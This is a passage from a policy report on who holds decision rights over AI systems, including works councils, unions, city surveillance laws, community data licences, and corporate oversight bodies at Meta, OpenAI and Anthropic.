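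Waiting can also make bad practices permanent. Because of the Omnibus, hiring tools that reach the market before December 2027 may escape the high-risk duties for years. The objection seems strong against detailed technical rules, but weak against a power to stop a specific danger that tests have already found.

### Who can start a case

Anyone can use the Commission's complaint tool to report a provider whose AI products the AI Office supervises. The office has also set up a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The office may open a case after a complaint but doesn't have to.

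If a national regulator makes a reasoned request, the AI Office must either agree to act or explain why it won't within four months. This deadline does not cover complaints from individuals. A tenants' group would therefore do better to persuade its national regulator to make the request, but it can't force the regulator to make one.

European data protection law gives people more leverage. Someone who complains to a data protection authority and hears nothing for three months can go to court. The court can make the authority deal with the complaint, though the authority normally keeps some discretion over the remedy.

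In California, the Attorney General decides whether the state sues. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private individuals can also ask for a court order, but only if they have lost money or property. Someone whom a company has put at risk without causing such a loss has to rely on an official to act, and officials have their own priorities. For example, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, including self-harm, not over the company's control of agents.

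Like the female council chiefs in India, a regulator that shares the concerns of people affected by an AI system benefits them, but they can't give it orders, and they lose the benefit if its leadership or budget changes. Their position is even worse when the state runs the system, as it did with SyRI.

Once the groups that sued over SyRI had brought an admissible case, the court had to rule on it and the government had to obey, whether or not a regulator agreed with them. Stakeholders came closer to binding control here than in any of the other cases, although the judges still made the decision. The claimants included established civil rights organisations, and the largest Dutch trade union federation joined the case. A single benefit recipient would have found it very hard to pay for two years of litigation against the state.

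## Decision rights held by workers, residents and company oversight bodies

The groups that stopped SyRI had to sue over a system the government was already using. Some workers, residents and company bodies have a say before anyone can use a system, because it needs their agreement or must at least be submitted to them first.

### German works councils

Employees elect a *works council* to represent them in dealings with their employer. German works councils have access to information, a right to be consulted or binding control, depending on the subject. The table is based on the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Works Constitution Act and on Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

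| Subject | What the employer must do | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for work that involves AI | Inform the council in good time and hand over the documents | Information access |
| Effects of those plans on employees | Discuss them while objections can still affect the plans | Consultation |
| Technology that can monitor employees | Reach agreement before using it | Binding control |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss | Obtain consent, even if AI drew them up | Binding control |

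The right over monitoring technology matters most for AI. The act covers devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", but courts have long held that it covers any device capable of monitoring them. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the industry association Bitkom, explains that the employer's intentions are irrelevant. Most workplace software keeps some record of what its users do, so employers regularly need the works council's consent for AI tools.

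In 2022, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a company needed its central works council's agreement to introduce Microsoft Office 365, because the software made it possible to monitor staff. The case was not about AI, but Microsoft has since added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the same software. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, uses Copilot as its main example and concludes that the works council's right of consent regularly applies when software has AI components.

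The right did not apply in a case the Hamburg Labour Court decided in January 2024. An employer had let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts they paid for themselves, and had published rules for its use. According to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*, the works council asked the court to make the employer block ChatGPT. The court refused. Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* explains that staff used the tool voluntarily and the employer could not see their data, so the court saw no risk that they would feel watched. The law firm FGvW contrasts this with a case where the employer provides the accounts and can analyse how staff use them.

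The works council in Hamburg was probably more worried about jobs than about surveillance, but a works council can have very little say over whether software replaces people, even if it has a strong say over whether the software records how fast they type. If AI leads to a major reorganisation, the employer must negotiate with the works council over whether and how to carry it out, but Covington notes that the council can't force an agreement on this. It can only force the employer to accept a *social plan*, which usually compensates the people who lose out.

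### How strong is the consent right?

If a works council and an employer can't agree on a monitoring tool, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair can break a tie. The council can stop the employer from acting alone, but it can't block the tool forever and may have to accept it on terms it dislikes.

The right is otherwise hard to evade. A labour court can stop a rollout or suspend a tool already in use until the employer has followed the procedure. Any agreement is binding. If the employer cancels it, the terms on matters the conciliation committee can decide stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Removing the right itself would require the German parliament to change the law, whereas a company can usually dissolve an advisory panel it set up.

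The works council has less control over the agenda. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* describes the right as defensive, meaning that it gives the council a say over what the employer chooses to introduce. The council also can't use the right to insist on rules about where the employer stores personal data or when it deletes that data. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling by a court in Hesse that data protection law falls outside this right.

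Many employers do not involve works councils as they should. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey of managers at 440 workplaces with works councils and on interviews with council representatives at 233 of them. Only 53% of the councils said that management always or regularly involved them when it introduced new technology. Many of the others had to fight to exercise rights they already had by law.

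The number of workplaces reporting an agreement specifically about AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Among the 160 workplaces surveyed in both years, it rose from two to 12, so a change in the sample does not fully explain the increase. The survey did not measure whether these agreements changed any AI tools.

German employers want to limit works councils' role in some cases and speed up the process, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). IG Metall, Germany's largest industrial union, opposes this, dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. The government has asked both sides for proposals that would make it easier to introduce AI. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the two sides had agreed on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of works councils.

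### The Hollywood writers' contract

American workers have no general right of this kind, so unions have to bargain for one. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. It won four main terms in its contract with the studios:

- AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
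- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is unlawful or breaches the contract.

Under the first term, a writer who rewrites an AI draft still gets the credit and pay of an original author. Studios may still generate scripts with AI, but they have much less financial reason to do so. The second term gives each writer a veto over using AI in their own work, and the third gives writers access to information.

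If a studio breaks these terms, the guild can take it to arbitration, and a court can enforce the arbitrator's decision. The guild generally can't strike over a breach while the contract is in force. Once the contract expires, the guild can strike, but it also has to win the same terms again, as it had to in 2026.

The fourth term is much weaker because it only preserves an argument. In December 2024, the guild urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained AI on its members' scripts, but it could not force them to. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June to protect characters they owned, so the lawsuit is poor evidence that the guild influenced them.

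### Worker seats on company boards

The best evidence suggests that giving workers a minority of board seats changes little, even though a board seat seems to offer more power than a works council or a union contract because the board oversees the whole company.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines an August 1994 German reform. Workers had been entitled to a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of most stock corporations. The reform ended this for smaller companies incorporated after that date, while older ones had to keep their worker seats. The researchers compared companies incorporated just before and just after the reform. They found that worker seats had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. The seats did not reduce investment and may have increased it.

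A 1991 Finnish law gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, reports that the law led to at most small improvements in job quality and had no effect on how many people quit. Interviews suggested that the representatives helped managers and workers share information but gave workers little extra power.

Suppose a board has six shareholder representatives, and three worker representatives who always vote together. If each shareholder representative votes independently, as the Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes, the workers decide the outcome in 50 of the 64 possible combinations of shareholder votes, or 78%. If the six shareholder representatives always vote together, the workers never decide it. Shareholders are most likely to unite on the questions where their interests differ most from the workers'.

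Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and attributed the small effects of codetermination laws partly to how little authority the laws give workers. They added that countries with these laws already tend to have unions that bargain over pay and strong informal ties between managers and staff, so board seats for workers may add little. The seats might have a larger effect in countries without such unions and ties.

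None of this research measured decisions about AI. Still, a developer that gave the public two of its nine board seats should not expect its models to change much as a result. The reserved posts for women in Indian villages had larger effects, but those women led their councils.

### Surveillance technology in Oakland

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws that require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before officials can buy or use it. Oakland, California, passed its law in 2018, following a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for camera feeds and other data from across the city. The council restricted the center to the port in 2014 after protests.

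Under the law, a department that wants to use a surveillance tool must write a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. It first submits both to the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of nine volunteers chosen by the mayor and council members. The commission can recommend that the council approve, change or reject the proposal. The council then holds a public hearing and votes. To approve a tool, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

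The commission can't block anything permanently. A department must consult it before going to the council, but if the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go ahead without one. The council has binding control, and residents can sue if the city breaks the law.

The council has followed the commission on some important questions. With the commission's support, it banned the city from using face recognition in 2019 and later banned predictive policing software. But the council could have refused, so both bans are better evidence of what the council wanted than of the commission's power.

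A dispute over Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read number plates, was a better test. In autumn 2025, the commission recommended against a police plan for a new contract with the company. That December, the council approved the contract with amendments.

Oakland residents had more influence over the police plan than claimants had over Smart Check in Amsterdam. The police had to publish the plan, answer a hostile panel and win a public vote. But the law covers only surveillance, so a model that ranked applicants for housing might need no vote if the city did not regard it as a surveillance tool.

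### Te Hiku Media's language data

A community needs no special law to withhold something it owns from developers who need it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe Māori. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading phrases. The competition produced 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition model.

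Te Hiku turned down a company's offer to buy language data. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings and shares them only under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori people.

Te Hiku has binding control over one dataset and the models built from it. Because it stores the recordings itself, it can enforce a refusal by not releasing them, but it might need to go to court if someone broke the licence after getting the data.

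Te Hiku has no such control over recordings of Māori speech that others hold. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had gathered in its competition. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but they could not withdraw the audio because Te Hiku had never held it. Owning data gives a community the most power when developers cannot get such data elsewhere.

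### Meta's Oversight Board

Some companies have created bodies to check their own decisions. The oldest well-known one is Meta's Oversight Board, which has decided cases about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2021. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them pick other members. It pays for the board through a separate trust, whose trustees formally appoint the members.

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's decision on whether a particular post stays up, unless this would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advice, although Meta must reply to them publicly. In June 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

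Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions for very few of the people who appeal to it. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of these cases. The board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta had often already admitted its mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall.

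The board's advice has probably had wider effects than its rulings. By its own count, the board has made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. In an early case, Meta's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it contained nudity. The board recommended better detection of text in such images. Meta improved the software, which then sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers in one 30-day period instead of removing them automatically.

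The three-quarters figure has the same weakness as the success rates in Spanish towns, since Meta may have accepted mainly the advice it found easy to follow or already agreed with. The breast cancer fix, for example, did not conflict with anything Meta wanted. Meta did not consult the board before ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. The board criticised the changes that April but had no power to reverse them.

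### Safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much broader power on paper. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change. The agreements let the committee require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

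The agreements also make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, because two state officials would have grounds to object. But neither the public nor OpenAI's staff can ask the committee for a ruling, and its deliberations are confidential. In a November 2025 interview with AP, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. They can't halt a release, but they elect some of Anthropic's directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, that number was to grow to a majority of the board. Trustees who disliked how Anthropic was releasing models could then choose directors willing to replace the chief executive. This power is serious, but using it would take too long to stop an imminent release.

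Shareholders can also overrule the trustees. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority increased as the trust gained power.

| | Oversight Board (Meta) | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Trustees of a trust that Meta set up | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
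| What it can stop | Meta's decision on a single post | The release of a model | Nothing directly, but it elects directors |
| Who can change its powers | Meta, the trustees and the board, by agreement | The foundation's board, within the agreements with the two states | Anthropic with the trustees, or a large majority of shareholders alone |
| Known use | 53 decisions in 2023 | No halted release made public | Has chosen directors, but no public clash with management |

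The lack of a known refusal by the oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence for or against their having real power, as with any unused veto. Unlike the Oakland commission, neither body has a public record of disputes to judge by. OpenAI could help by publishing how many releases its committee has delayed or changed, which would not require revealing technical details.

### Who has the final say?

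Many AI companies do not make clear who could stop a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

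Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, the strongest part of their decision-making. But a company can describe who prepares a report and who signs it without stating who can overrule that person. For example, OpenAI's framework has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

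Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight of risk at only three companies: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. Under OpenAI's framework, the board can reverse a decision, and under Naver's, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. At most of the other companies, the chief executive kept a lot of discretion and faced little challenge from the board.

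Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which earned it a score of 75% on this criterion. Under the framework, the trust is entitled to see safety reports before a release and to be consulted on changes to the policy. These are rights to information and consultation, so a high oversight score does not mean that the overseer can block a release or a policy change.

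The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and they involve some subjective judgment. A company with a vague framework might still have a very cautious chief executive, and the frameworks may have changed since the assessment. But vagueness matters more now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

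Companies could fix this without new research. On risk governance, the median company scored 20%, while a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 75%. A framework could name the person or body that can halt a release and who, if anyone, can overrule them.

### Expertise, insiders and delay

Critics of such bodies doubt that ordinary workers or residents know enough to judge AI systems. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, only 37% of German works councils at workplaces using AI thought they had enough expertise to understand it. The law lets them bring in an outside expert, normally at the employer's expense, but just 17% had used this right.

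Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that public bodies can hear from experts, provided that the experts compete, since a single group of them could control the decision. Some questions also need little technical knowledge. An employee doesn't need to understand a neural network to know whether she wants her manager to see a score of her mood. But a panel of randomly chosen users would be a poor choice for judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

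A second worry is that these bodies mainly represent insiders. Works councils help set hiring guidelines, but job applicants don't vote for the councils. The writers' contract protects people who already write for the studios, not viewers or writers outside the guild. The bodies at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are even further from the public, because users elect none of their members. This is a good reason not to treat one group's consent as everyone's, but a weaker reason to take away that group's decision rights, since applicants would gain nothing if employers wrote the hiring guidelines alone.

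Employers complain most about delay. The law firm Luther argues that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. A council can also hold up a harmless tool to win a concession on something else. The delay can do serious harm if the tool would have made work safer, and the people who would have benefited may never find out.

The available evidence suggests that these decision rights have not stopped useful technology on a large scale. All the workplaces in the German survey had works councils, yet the share using at least one AI application in regular operation rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. The survey had no comparison group, so the share might have risen faster without the councils.

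Deadlines and tie-breakers can limit the damage when a body uses its veto stubbornly. Oakland's commission has 90 days to act, and a German employer can take a deadlock to the conciliation committee. Neither method suits every decision. A tie-breaker works well for a disagreement over how long to keep typing records. But if a safety committee has 90 days to object to a dangerous model and the release then goes ahead automatically, managers could wait out the deadline.
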